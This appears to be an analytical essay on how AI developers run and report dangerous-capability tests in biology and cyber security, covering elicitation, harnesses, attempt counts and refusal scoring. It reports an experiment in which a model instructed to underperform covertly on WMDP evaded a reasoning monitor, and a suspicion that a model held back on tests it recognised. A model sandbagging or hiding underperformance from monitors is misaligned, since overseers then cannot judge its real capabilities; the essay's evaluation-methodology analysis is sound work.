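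Saturation may explain why some older biology tests have disappeared from developers' reports. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. They also thought WMDP was less informative than the virology test, since many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. A saturated test can still be useful for comparing developers. If every strong model scores near the maximum and one developer reports a much lower score, the most likely explanation is something about how that developer ran the test. Dropping a saturated test therefore removes little information about the models, but more about how developers test them.

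Differences between safety frameworks account for other gaps. OpenAI uses tests of protein design because its Critical level in biology concerns experts who design new threats. Those tests have no obvious place in a framework concerned mainly with novices. In 2025 Google was testing Gemini 2.5 Pro against two defined cyber security levels, while Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic also did no chemical testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helps to explain why only Google and xAI reported the chemistry part of WMDP. This reason is the easiest for an outsider to assess, because the frameworks are public. But each developer writes its own framework and can usually describe a test as more or less relevant to it.

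Developers have good reason to keep some findings secret. In testing for GPT-6.2, two experts in pandemic science used a model with its safeguards off to look for dangerous biological ideas. Turner reports that OpenAI kept the details private because publishing them could have drawn attention to harmful insights. OpenAI did publish the experts' general verdict that the model was weak at this kind of work, which suggests that developers can disclose a good deal even about very sensitive tests. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for leaving out a percentage score on a public question set, because the score contains no dangerous instructions. Ho and Berg make a similar point about missing details. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 set the level of "significant additional risk" in one trial at five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%. The report did not give the highest possible score, although that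 number seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

Some tests are expensive, such as physical laboratory trials and ExploitGym, where each of 869 challenges can run for hours. The virology test is cheap because it is short and a computer can mark it. A company that has just trained a frontier model can afford it, so cost is unlikely to explain why a large developer reports no biology score. Staff time may matter more, because someone has to obtain the questions, build the harness and check the results, often in the last weeks before a release. Private tests also require an agreement with their owners, and Ho and Berg suggest that developers may find it simpler to do the work in-house.

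Of the reasons for leaving out a test, an unwelcome result matters most for detecting slant, and leaving out such results can distort a report even when every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer's model is exactly at the indicative threshold on four tests, so each score is equally likely to land above or below it. If the developer picks two tests in advance and publishes both, the probability that neither score exceeds the threshold is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If it runs all four and then picks which two to publish, it needs only two scores below the threshold, and the probability rises to 11/16, or about 69%. This calculation assumes the four results are independent. Results from real tests of one subject are related, which makes the advantage smaller.

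The documents provide no clear case of a developer that ran a shared dangerous-capability test, disliked the score and hid it. OpenAI published a virology score far above its own threshold, which is some evidence against the suspicion that developers simply hide worrying results. A milder kind of selection does occur. thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon compares the model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always comes out ahead. The clearest example concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, so it isn't evidence that Google understated a dangerous capability, but it shows how the choice of which results to print can skew readers' impressions even when the figures are correct.

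If a developer drops a test and says it is saturated, a rival's near-perfect score on that test supports the claim, and a harder replacement in the same subject makes it more believable. OpenAI did something similar while keeping ExploitBench. Its second version of the test contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. A list of planned tests, published before the results came in, would be stronger evidence, because readers could use it to find tests that a developer ran once and never mentioned. Comparing one model report with the last shows only which previously published tests were removed.

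## How the model is set up for the test

Elicitation can change a model's score by tens of points, and developers warn that their tests may miss some of what a model can do.

OpenAI describes Astra's capability results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because other prompts, extra training, longer runs or different supporting software might bring out abilities that its testers did not see. A model that completes an attack once in a fair test has that ability, even if it fails later, whereas a failure shows only that the model could not complete the attack with that setup on that attempt. A score can also be too high, for example because the answers leaked into the training data, in which case it is not a lower bound.

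### How under-elicitation makes a model look safer

Poor elicitation matters most when a score falls below an indicative threshold. Astra's virology score was far above OpenAI's threshold, so a better setup could not have changed the conclusion. On the AAV capsid test, Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI treats that result as evidence that the model is below the Critical level in biology. This inference is sound only if no realistic change to the setup would have raised the score to 0.600.

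A model that could score 65% on a test with a threshold of 60% might score only 55% under a short time limit. The developer would then report 55% and might decide that the model needs no further safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies on a negative result of this kind. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level in cyber security partly because the model could not produce working exploits of critical severity against widely used, well-protected programs. OpenAI had tried hard to get the model to succeed, using large amounts of computing power and automatic checks on its progress. It then applied the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse on other cyber tests. The conclusion for all three models therefore depends on how well OpenAI drew out Sol's abilities.

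A model could also lower its own score. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to, and Anthropic found no sign of such behaviour when it monitored Claude Opus 5. But testers can no longer assume that a model is trying its best just because its reasoning looks honest.

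### Which version of the model took the test

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and outside testers often receive an early one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, worked with early checkpoints of Opus 5, and SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra. Later checkpoints are usually more capable because they have had more training. But safety training can make a later checkpoint refuse more often, so an early one may score higher or lower than the released model.

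Anthropic says the results in its Opus 5 report come from the model's final version unless it specifies otherwise. OpenAI compares new models with recent versions of older ones and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those it published at launch.

Scores can change between reports even when the tester and the model's name stay the same. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the security company Irregular had measured a 56% average success rate for Sol on its evasion challenges. In September, Irregular published its assessment of Astra, which gave 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. The September figures show almost no difference between the models, but a reader who compared Astra's score with Sol's July score would think the newer model was slightly worse at evasion. Sol's lower score in September could be due to chance or to a change in the model, the test or the settings.

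### Whether the safeguards were on

The model itself may still refuse requests after a tester switches off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful conversations. To remove those refusals as well, the developer has to supply a version of the model with its safeguards off.

A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task it could do, so the test can measure willingness instead of ability. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which reveals little about its ability. The version with safeguards off attempted the tasks but fell well short of running a campaign alone, which is better evidence of what the model can do.

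Safeguards are an even bigger problem for anyone who tests a rival's model, because only the rival can turn them all off. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life science tests in its launch table for Astra because the models refused most of the questions. The effect also varies between developers, so two equally capable models could get quite different scores through their public services. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's safety classifiers intervened 5% of the time with Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a general capability test, down from 42% previously, while OpenAI's classifiers never intervened with Sol.

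A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could get from the released product, while a test with safeguards off estimates what the model could do if someone bypassed the protections or stole the model, or if the model itself acted against its instructions. Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so they should be compared with the safeguards-off score. Astra's two scores would differ widely in cyber security, because the released model refuses to write working demonstrations of exploits and would presumably score close to zero on ExploitBench.

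A safeguards-off version does not always score higher, though. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on several of its tests for the Critical level in biology:

| Test | Astra with refusal training | Safeguards-off version | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |
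| Protein binding (since retired) | 0.0% | 0.0% | Higher |

The safeguards-off version did better on two of the tests and worse on one. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain them. They may also reflect other differences in training as well as refusals, because this version is a separately trained model. For the human protein, OpenAI put the higher score in its results table, which is sensible in a safety test because the main danger is underestimating the model.

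### How much the model reasons

Most current models reason in writing before they answer, and the user or tester can choose how much with a setting called reasoning effort. Higher effort gives the model more room to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, so it usually raises scores on difficult tasks. It also costs more and takes longer.

A single score doesn't show how much effort the model was set to use. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to publish curves that show the score at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the model would probably have done better with more effort, and the highest published score is clearly a lower bound on what it can do. If the curve has flattened by then, more effort of the same kind is unlikely to help, although a better harness still might.

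Curves can also change which model appears more dangerous. If model A scores 30% at low effort and 60% at high effort, while model B scores 50% at both, A has the higher maximum, but B would be more useful to an attacker with little money. A table of maximum scores would show only that A is ahead. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists only each highest score at any level of effort.

Readers can't directly compare different developers' curves. Developers define their own effort levels, so "high" at one company may involve much more reasoning than "high" at another. Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, are a more exact measure, but companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Cost in dollars is easier to compare across companies, but a price cut would shift the whole curve without any change in the model. OpenAI estimates costs for some of its curves by simulation.

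Some products also run several lines of reasoning in parallel. GPT-5.5 Pro does this with the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, which takes more computing power. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good estimates for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. The GPT-5.6 report gives both models' scores on two tests of biological design, and the differences were small. Pro scored 16.5% on DNA design, compared with 13.82% for the standard model, and 0.0% on protein binding, compared with 0.4%. The tests were very hard for both models, so these results don't show how much parallel reasoning would add in cyber security.

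### What the tools and the harness contribute

On a long task, the harness selects what to keep when the work no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. If the harness drops the record of a failed approach, the model may waste hours trying it again.

The largest published harness effect for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. The model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% on a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

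OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% in its launch table, next to 30.2% for Opus 5, and explained in a footnote that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI said the harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The gap in the table is 69.7 points, but it falls to 32.5 points with Astra's score from the standard harness, so the choice of harness accounts for more than half of it. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a harness built around its own features.

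OpenAI's description of a new feature in Codex, its coding product, suggests why context management can matter so much. Older systems summarise the work so far whenever the context window fills up, and each summary can lose details such as why a fix failed. These losses can add up over a task that takes hundreds of steps. With the new feature, Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier work.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suit different purposes. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between developers. The higher score is closer to what Astra can actually do, and safety assessors need to know that because an attacker would choose the best harness available. A developer that reported a dangerous-capability score only from a neutral harness could therefore understate the risk, even if its procedure was fair.

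Smaller changes to the setup matter too. Some runs of ExploitBench use nudges, which are messages that the harness sends automatically to encourage a model that stops early or warn it that its budget is running out. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported average scores out of 16 with and without nudges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 9.90 with them and 9.55 without. GPT-5.5 scored 5.51 with them and 4.30 without, so the gap between the two models was 4.4 points with nudges and 5.3 without. However, GPT-5.5's run without nudges also used a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, so these figures don't show which change lowered its score.

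Hardware and background information are also part of the setup. For the AAV capsid test, OpenAI's July report describes a computer with a graphics processor, which speeds up the training of prediction models, while its September report describes one with only an ordinary processor. Sol's score is the same in both reports and almost equal to Astra's. If the descriptions are accurate and OpenAI reused Sol's earlier result, Astra, the newer model, scored about the same as Sol on a weaker computer. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI gave its models only a general description of the task and no source code. The benchmark also has an easier version that describes the flaw to the model, so a rival that used that version could report a higher score for a weaker model.

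### Limits on time, turns and tokens

Every test needs a limit on how much the model can do. A time limit stops the model after a number of hours, a turn limit after a number of exchanges with the harness, and a token limit after a certain amount of text. Each puts a different kind of model at a disadvantage, such as one that runs on slow servers under a time limit, or one that works in many small steps under a turn limit.

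A model's setup can greatly affect how it compares with others. On OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra scored 39.0%. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Sol scored so low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is 7.1 times Sol's original score, but only 3.4 times the higher one.

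Anthropic had a related problem with the original ExploitBench, which allows five hours per attempt. Opus 5 reasons for longer at higher effort, so some attempts could have run out of time before using all 300 turns. Anthropic raised the time limit to 12 hours, so that the turn limit was the one that constrained attempts.

The budget can also change how two models compare. Anthropic reports ExploitGym results with two-hour and six-hour limits. thezvi reads the chart as showing Opus 5 close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger cyber model, after two hours and further behind after six. Publishing only the two-hour results would make the weaker model look nearly as dangerous as the stronger one and understate what both could do with more time.

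The UK AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 a generous limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attacks, but still thought a higher limit would probably improve performance.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their settings for ExploitBench and ExploitGym in some detail, which gives a reader an unusually good chance to compare the companies' methods. The ExploitBench results for Astra and Opus 5 line up as follows:

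| Setting on ExploitBench | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 100% | 70% |
| Access level | Less restricted tier | Internal |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any level | Higher levels, not named |
| Harness | Updated internal system | The benchmark authors' own, slightly adjusted |
| Nudges | Not stated | Yes |
| Turn limit | Not stated | 300 |
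| Time limit | Not stated | 12 hours |
| Attempts per flaw | 5 | 3, picked at random from 5 |
| Metric | Share of 16 steps reached in any attempt, with full marks for running the attacker's code | Share of 16 steps reached, with no stated rule on full marks |

OpenAI describes Astra's access in two ways. Its launch announcement says that Astra took both tests without production safeguards. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that Astra's cyber results reflected Daybreak Blue access, a tier it offers to approved security defenders, rather than the default configuration. The two descriptions may refer to the same setup. But if the tier kept some protections, Astra could have scored higher without them on ExploitGym, though not on ExploitBench, where it already had full marks.

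The difference in attempts favours Astra. Opus 5 reached an average of 10.14 of the 16 steps in each nudged attempt, or 63%. Combining three attempts raised that to 70%, so the second and third added about 7 points. On average, each further attempt adds no more than the one before it, because fewer new steps are left to reach. A fourth and fifth attempt should therefore raise Opus 5 by at most another 7 points, to about 77%. OpenAI's rule on full marks might add a little more if Anthropic did not use it.

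The other known differences are also too small to explain the gap. Nudges raised Opus 5's average by only about half a step, from 9.62 to 10.14, and its 70% already includes them. OpenAI says that its new metric and software raised ExploitBench scores slightly compared with its July report. Astra also reached 100% at the lowest effort that OpenAI tried, so a large reasoning budget cannot explain its lead. The differences in setup do not explain Astra's higher rank on this test, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data, which might.

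ExploitGym has more gaps in the record:

| Setting on ExploitGym | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 42.4% | 22.0% in OpenAI's table, a chart in Anthropic's report |
| Access level | Less restricted tier | Internal |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any level | Not stated |
| Version of the test | Updated "v1", always offline | Not stated |
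| Target's own defences | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit | None | 2 hours and 6 hours |
| Token limit | Yes, amount not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts per flaw | Not stated | Not stated |
| Metric | Share of 869 flaws exploited as intended | Number of flaws exploited as intended |
| Judge of the intended flaw | An AI agent, model not stated | The model under test |

The missing detail that could matter most is whether the target's standard protections were on. ExploitGym can run with them on or off, and a target is presumably easier to attack with them off. Neither company specified the setting in its description of its results. The number of attempts could also make a large difference if one company counted a task as solved when any of several tries succeeded.

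Some of the known differences probably have little effect or put Astra at a disadvantage. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models but says the models are fast enough that this has little impact. The updated version of ExploitGym prevents the model from installing extra software, which removes a possible source of help as well as some ways to cheat. If Anthropic used an earlier version, Opus 5 may have had more tools.

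The 20.4-point gap amounts to about 177 more working exploits. With 869 tasks, two equally capable models would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance. Astra is therefore probably the stronger model on ExploitGym too, but this ranking is less certain than the one on ExploitBench because the undisclosed settings could have large effects. The size of the gap is too uncertain to claim that Astra is, for example, twice as good at writing exploits.

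Models with closer scores can't be ranked reliably. On ExploitBench, Sol scored 78.5% in OpenAI's table and Mythos 5 scored 78% in Anthropic's, but Sol had five attempts and Mythos 5 had three. By the same reasoning as for Opus 5, five attempts could have raised Mythos 5's score to as much as 88%, so Sol's half-point lead isn't evidence that it is the better model. On ExploitGym, OpenAI lists 30.3% for Sol and 28.4% for Claude Fable 5, and explains that the second figure comes from Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. That difference could be due to chance even if the settings were identical.

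### Measuring and disclosing elicitation

Anthropic ran ExploitBench with and without nudges. This is a simple elicitation experiment, which compares one model's scores under different setups. The UK AI Security Institute has published a protocol for such experiments.

A tester who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best one will often pick one that happened to do well on those tasks. To avoid this, the tester can choose the prompt using one set of tasks and measure its effect on another. This is difficult with small tests, because splitting 41 tasks in two leaves too few to detect anything but a very large improvement. A fair comparison between developers also requires a similar amount of effort on each model. If one team spends two months improving its harness and another spends two days, the difference in their scores partly reflects the extra engineering work.

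Developers have two main reasons to keep elicitation details private. The first is commercial, since a harness that helps a model write exploits may also help it write ordinary software, and competitors would like to copy it. The second is that a precise account of how to get the most out of a model in a cyber attack could help attackers, especially if they can already use that model or a similar one.

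Both reasons apply to prompts, special tools and the inner workings of a harness, but they are much weaker for most of the blank entries in the two tables above, such as time limits and numbers of attempts.

The proposed remedy for sensitive details is for the developer to give its full setup to a government institute or another trusted tester, which would then state publicly whether the elicitation was adequate. Anthropic did something similar for ExploitBench. It ran its own models and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Transcripts are more informative than scores because they can show whether a model gave up, ran out of turns or refused. But they can't show what the model would have done with a better harness, so the third party has to run the model itself to find that out.

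Outside testers need enough time and access to elicit what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute had little time with Astra when it studied how easily people could monitor the model, and it did not complete the tests in which the model acts on its own. OpenAI's public interface also often omitted the summaries of Astra's reasoning that the institute wanted to use, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber attacks. A third party working under such limits may elicit less from the model than its developer did, so its lower score would be weak evidence that the developer had exaggerated the danger.

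## How answers are scored and which tasks are counted

Differences in scoring rules and task choice are often easier to handle than differences in elicitation, because a reader who knows the rule can sometimes work out the score under another rule, or at least how much it could differ.

### One right answer or every right answer

Besides the multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends, the Virology Capabilities Test has an easier one, in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the two formats for OpenAI's o1 and its later model o3:

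| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, run by OpenAI | 59% | 59% |
| Multiple-response, run by SecureBio | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's published results suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at practical virology, while SecureBio's showed a gain of 9 points. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format.

The harder format can separate models better because it magnifies differences in their accuracy on individual statements. Suppose that every question lists five statements and that a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵), and one that judges 85% correctly does so 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so a 4-point gain on individual statements becomes a 9-point gain on the test. Random guessing also succeeds less often, about 3% of the time with five statements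 to tick or leave blank, compared with 20% on a single-answer question with five options. The real questions have four to ten statements, and a model's errors on them are probably related, so these figures are only an illustration.

OpenAI's use of the easier format isn't good evidence of slant, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI has since switched to that method. Testers have used these versions:

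| Model | Report date | Format of the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | April 2025 | Single answer, early question set |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Multiple-response |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Single answer, early question set |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Multiple-response, 350 questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Multiple-response, 322 questions |

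Google's score therefore can't be compared directly with the one Anthropic published a month earlier. It can't be compared with the expert average of 22.1% either, since the experts took the multiple-response version.

SecureBio said its test had 322 questions when it reported on GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026. The question count OpenAI gave in July may reflect a larger set, or it may be out of date. SecureBio also reports scores on a text-only subset separately from the full test. xAI's 2025 score for Grok 4 covers only text questions, so it should be compared with other text-only scores. A model that reads images badly could do much better on the subset than on the whole test.

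ProtocolQA has a similar problem. In the original multiple-choice version, the model only has to recognise the correct repair to a failed experiment, while in OpenAI's open-ended version it has to come up with the repair itself. Astra scored 41.36% on the open-ended version. It might score much higher on the original, and no formula converts one score into the other. Written answers also need a grader, human or automated, to decide whether a differently worded repair is correct. Reed and colleagues credit OpenAI with explaining the change of format very clearly in the o3 report.

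Even developers that use the original questions may report different parts of a test. In spring 2025, Google reported ProtocolQA and two other parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic reported the same three and added FigQA, which asks about scientific figures. Anthropic's average would therefore include a skill that Google's would not, so a reader should compare the parts one by one.

### Partial credit and graders

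Many cyber tests give credit for partial progress, and the amount of credit can change what a result seems to show. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test on the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. The model received 50 categories of crash and had five attempts at each. An attempt earned 0 for no progress, 0.5 for a controlled crash or similar partial success, and 1 for running the attacker's code. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them:

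| Scoring rule | All bugs present | Two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any success, partial or full | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Average, with half credit for partial success | 78.2% | 44.8% |
| Full success only | 72.4% | 4.4% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. If Anthropic had published only the top row, the model's ability would have looked independent of the two bugs. The bottom row shows that without the bugs, the model could still make progress but rarely finish an attack. Full success is the better guide to severe harm, while partial credit is more useful for spotting progress before a model can complete the whole task.

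Removing the bugs also reversed the ranking of two weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. One hypothesis is that Sonnet could find the two bugs but not exploit them, and searched more widely once they were gone.

Changing the grader can also affect scores. In July 2026, OpenAI used the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, the set of browser flaws. It then found that this grader could not always trace a flaw to the correct source files, which limited the highest possible score. For Astra's report in September, OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the expected files stops the attack, and it told the benchmark's maintainer about the improvement. Until other testers adopt it, a rival that uses the public grader could get a lower score for the same work.

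### Several attempts at one task

Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose it solves a task on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that 12 attempts all fail is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The expected score on that task is therefore 20% at pass@1 and about 93% at pass@12.

Testers don't know the true success rate, so they make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k as

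1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, for example, there are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 70 of them contain no success. The estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%.

The standard estimator is more accurate on average than putting the measured 20% into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. That simpler method gives results that are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the answer by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The two methods give closer results as the number of attempts grows. The tester then averages the standard estimates over all the tasks.

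OpenAI published both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, the test of analysing programs without their source code:

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Astra leads by 32.1 points on one attempt and by 30.5 points within four attempts. A reader who compared a one-attempt score with a four-attempt score could get a lead as small as 19.3 points or as large as 43.3.

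One column cannot be calculated from the other. If every task were equally hard for Sol, its 55.9% success rate on the first attempt would imply a success rate of 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%, within four attempts. It scored only 68.7%, so it must have solved some tasks fairly reliably and failed others almost every time. Another model with the same first-attempt score could gain far more from extra attempts if its failures were spread more evenly across tasks.

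The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked and try again if it has not, so pass@k is a reasonable measure. But repeated attempts can be expensive and attract a defender's attention. OpenAI gave both reasons for scoring CVE-Bench by pass@1, averaged over three runs. The same July report used pass@4 for protein binding and pass@1 for DNA design, so even two biology scores from one developer may be based on different numbers of attempts.

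On ExploitBench, OpenAI counts a step as reached if any of five attempts reaches it. If one attempt reaches six steps and another reaches a seventh but misses two of the six, the model gets credit for all seven, although no single attempt reached every one.

Majority voting also uses many attempts at each question, but the tester marks only the most frequent answer. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, a vote over 32 answers will almost always be right. If it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and chooses each of three wrong answers slightly more often, the vote will usually be wrong. The model would get credit for that second question more than 99.9% of the time under pass@32.

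Voting suits question sets because a user can do it without knowing the right answer. Pass@k would make little sense for these sets because random guessing among four options would score about 97% at pass@12.

OpenAI uses voting to score its tacit-knowledge test, the 60 questions about practical know-how. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra's 63.3% is based on the most frequent of 32 answers. The 80% threshold is also based on human experts' most common answers. If a rival reported the average accuracy of single answers, its score would measure something different.

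### When a model refuses

Testers have to decide how to score the questions that a model refuses. Let a be the share of questions the model answers correctly and r the share it refuses. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of a, excluding them gives a / (1 − r), and counting them as correct gives a + r.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 show how much the treatment of refusals can matter. On the tacit-knowledge test, the model scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with them counted as correct. Excluding them would give about 80%, which is at the indicative threshold. OpenAI's July 2026 report showed the 65% score in a chart and explained in the text why it was so low. The same report gave GPT-5.6 Terra a score of 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct. Comparing these two scores suggests a gain of 19 points, but the gain is only 0.3 points if refusals are counted as correct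 for both models.

For Astra, OpenAI gave both its raw scores and the scores with refusals counted as correct. The middle column below is calculated from those two figures:

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
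| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

In TroubleshootingBench, the model must find realistic errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. The tacit-knowledge test is the only test on which the treatment of refusals affects whether Astra crosses the threshold.

The treatment of refusals also affects the comparison with SecureBio's 57.8% on the virology test. OpenAI's raw score is 2 points lower, but excluding refusals, as SecureBio does, raises it to 60.2%, which is 2.4 points higher than SecureBio's. Either difference could be due to chance, but a reader who used the raw score might wrongly suspect that OpenAI got worse performance from its own model than the outside tester did.

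Counting refusals as correct is cautious, because it assumes that the model could have answered every question it declined. GPT-Rosalind-6, a specialised version of Astra that OpenAI offers to approved biology organisations, gives some idea of how realistic that is. It has the same weights as Astra and no additional training, but it answers more sensitive questions. Infobae reports that it refused 9.4% of the tacit-knowledge questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Its raw score was 78.3%, and its adjusted score was 85.0%.

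On this 60-question test, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, and Rosalind's correspond to 47 and 4. If nothing else changed, Rosalind answered 12 more questions than Astra and got 9 of them right. Counting refusals as correct would have predicted 12 right answers, excluding refusals would have predicted about 10, and counting them as wrong would have predicted none. Twelve questions are too few to show which rule works best in general, but the experiment suggests that Astra could have correctly answered most of the questions it refused and that its adjusted score of 90% was somewhat too high.

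Excluding refusals works well when there are few of them. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a SecureBio test about especially dangerous viruses. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but the questions that a cautious model answers may be unusually easy or hard. GPT-5.5's score of 64.7% is much more informative because the model refused only 0.1% of the questions. SecureBio marks results with many refusals on its charts.

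Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then suggested a supposedly safer alternative that still solved part of it. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run, yet some of its answers earned credit. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude every run with a refusal statement, even those where the model did useful work. This could understate the danger, since an attacker could ignore the statement and use the answer.

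Changes in refusals can look like changes in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some biology tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training. Refusals lower raw scores, however. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter author thezvi suspects that Astra scored slightly lower on the High-level biology tests because it detected that it was being tested and held back. OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusal boundaries before release, so additional refusals could also explain the lower scores. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

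### Missing tasks

Developers sometimes run only part of a test. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges in July 2026 because it had trouble getting the others to work on its systems. Even without any information about the six missing challenges, a reader can calculate limits on the full score. The lowest possible score assumes that the model would have failed all six, and the highest assumes that it would have solved them all. If s is the score on the 34 challenges, the full score must lie between

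0.85s and 0.85s + 0.15.

A model that solved 27 of the 34, or 79%, would therefore score between 27/40 and 33/40 on the full test, or 67.5% to 82.5%. Other scores give these ranges:

| Score on 34 challenges | Lowest score on all 40 | Highest score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 32% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 83% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% |

The range is always 15 points wide but is not centred on the published score. A weak model could score much higher on the full test than on the subset, and a strong model could score much lower. The upper limit matters most in a safety assessment. For example, to be certain that the full score is below a threshold of 80%, a developer would need a score below about 76.5% on the 34 challenges.

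These limits describe the worst cases. If the six challenges were missing at random, the published score would be a fair estimate of the full one, apart from sampling error. But technical problems may not occur at random, because challenges with complicated software are probably more likely to break and may also be harder to solve.

Anthropic left out five of Cybench's 40 challenges when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, again because of infrastructure constraints. According to *Section 3*, the model solved the other 35 at pass@1. Even if it had failed the missing five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set, slightly below the 89% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Since it solved all the others, it is unlikely to have failed these five, so the omission probably doesn't change the conclusion that Mythos Preview had reached the top of this test.

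The same method applies to the virology test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on what it described as 350 questions. If the 322-question version is that set with 28 questions removed, Sol's score on it could be anywhere from 51.6% to 60.3%. Astra's 55.78% is near the middle of that range, so the two published scores aren't enough to determine which model did better on the shared questions.

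Comparisons within one developer's report are usually more reliable than comparisons between developers, provided that every model took the same subset of tasks. A reader who has each developer's results for every task it ran can compare their models on the tasks that both ran. If each developer omits six of 40 tasks, both will have run at least 28 of the same ones.

### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

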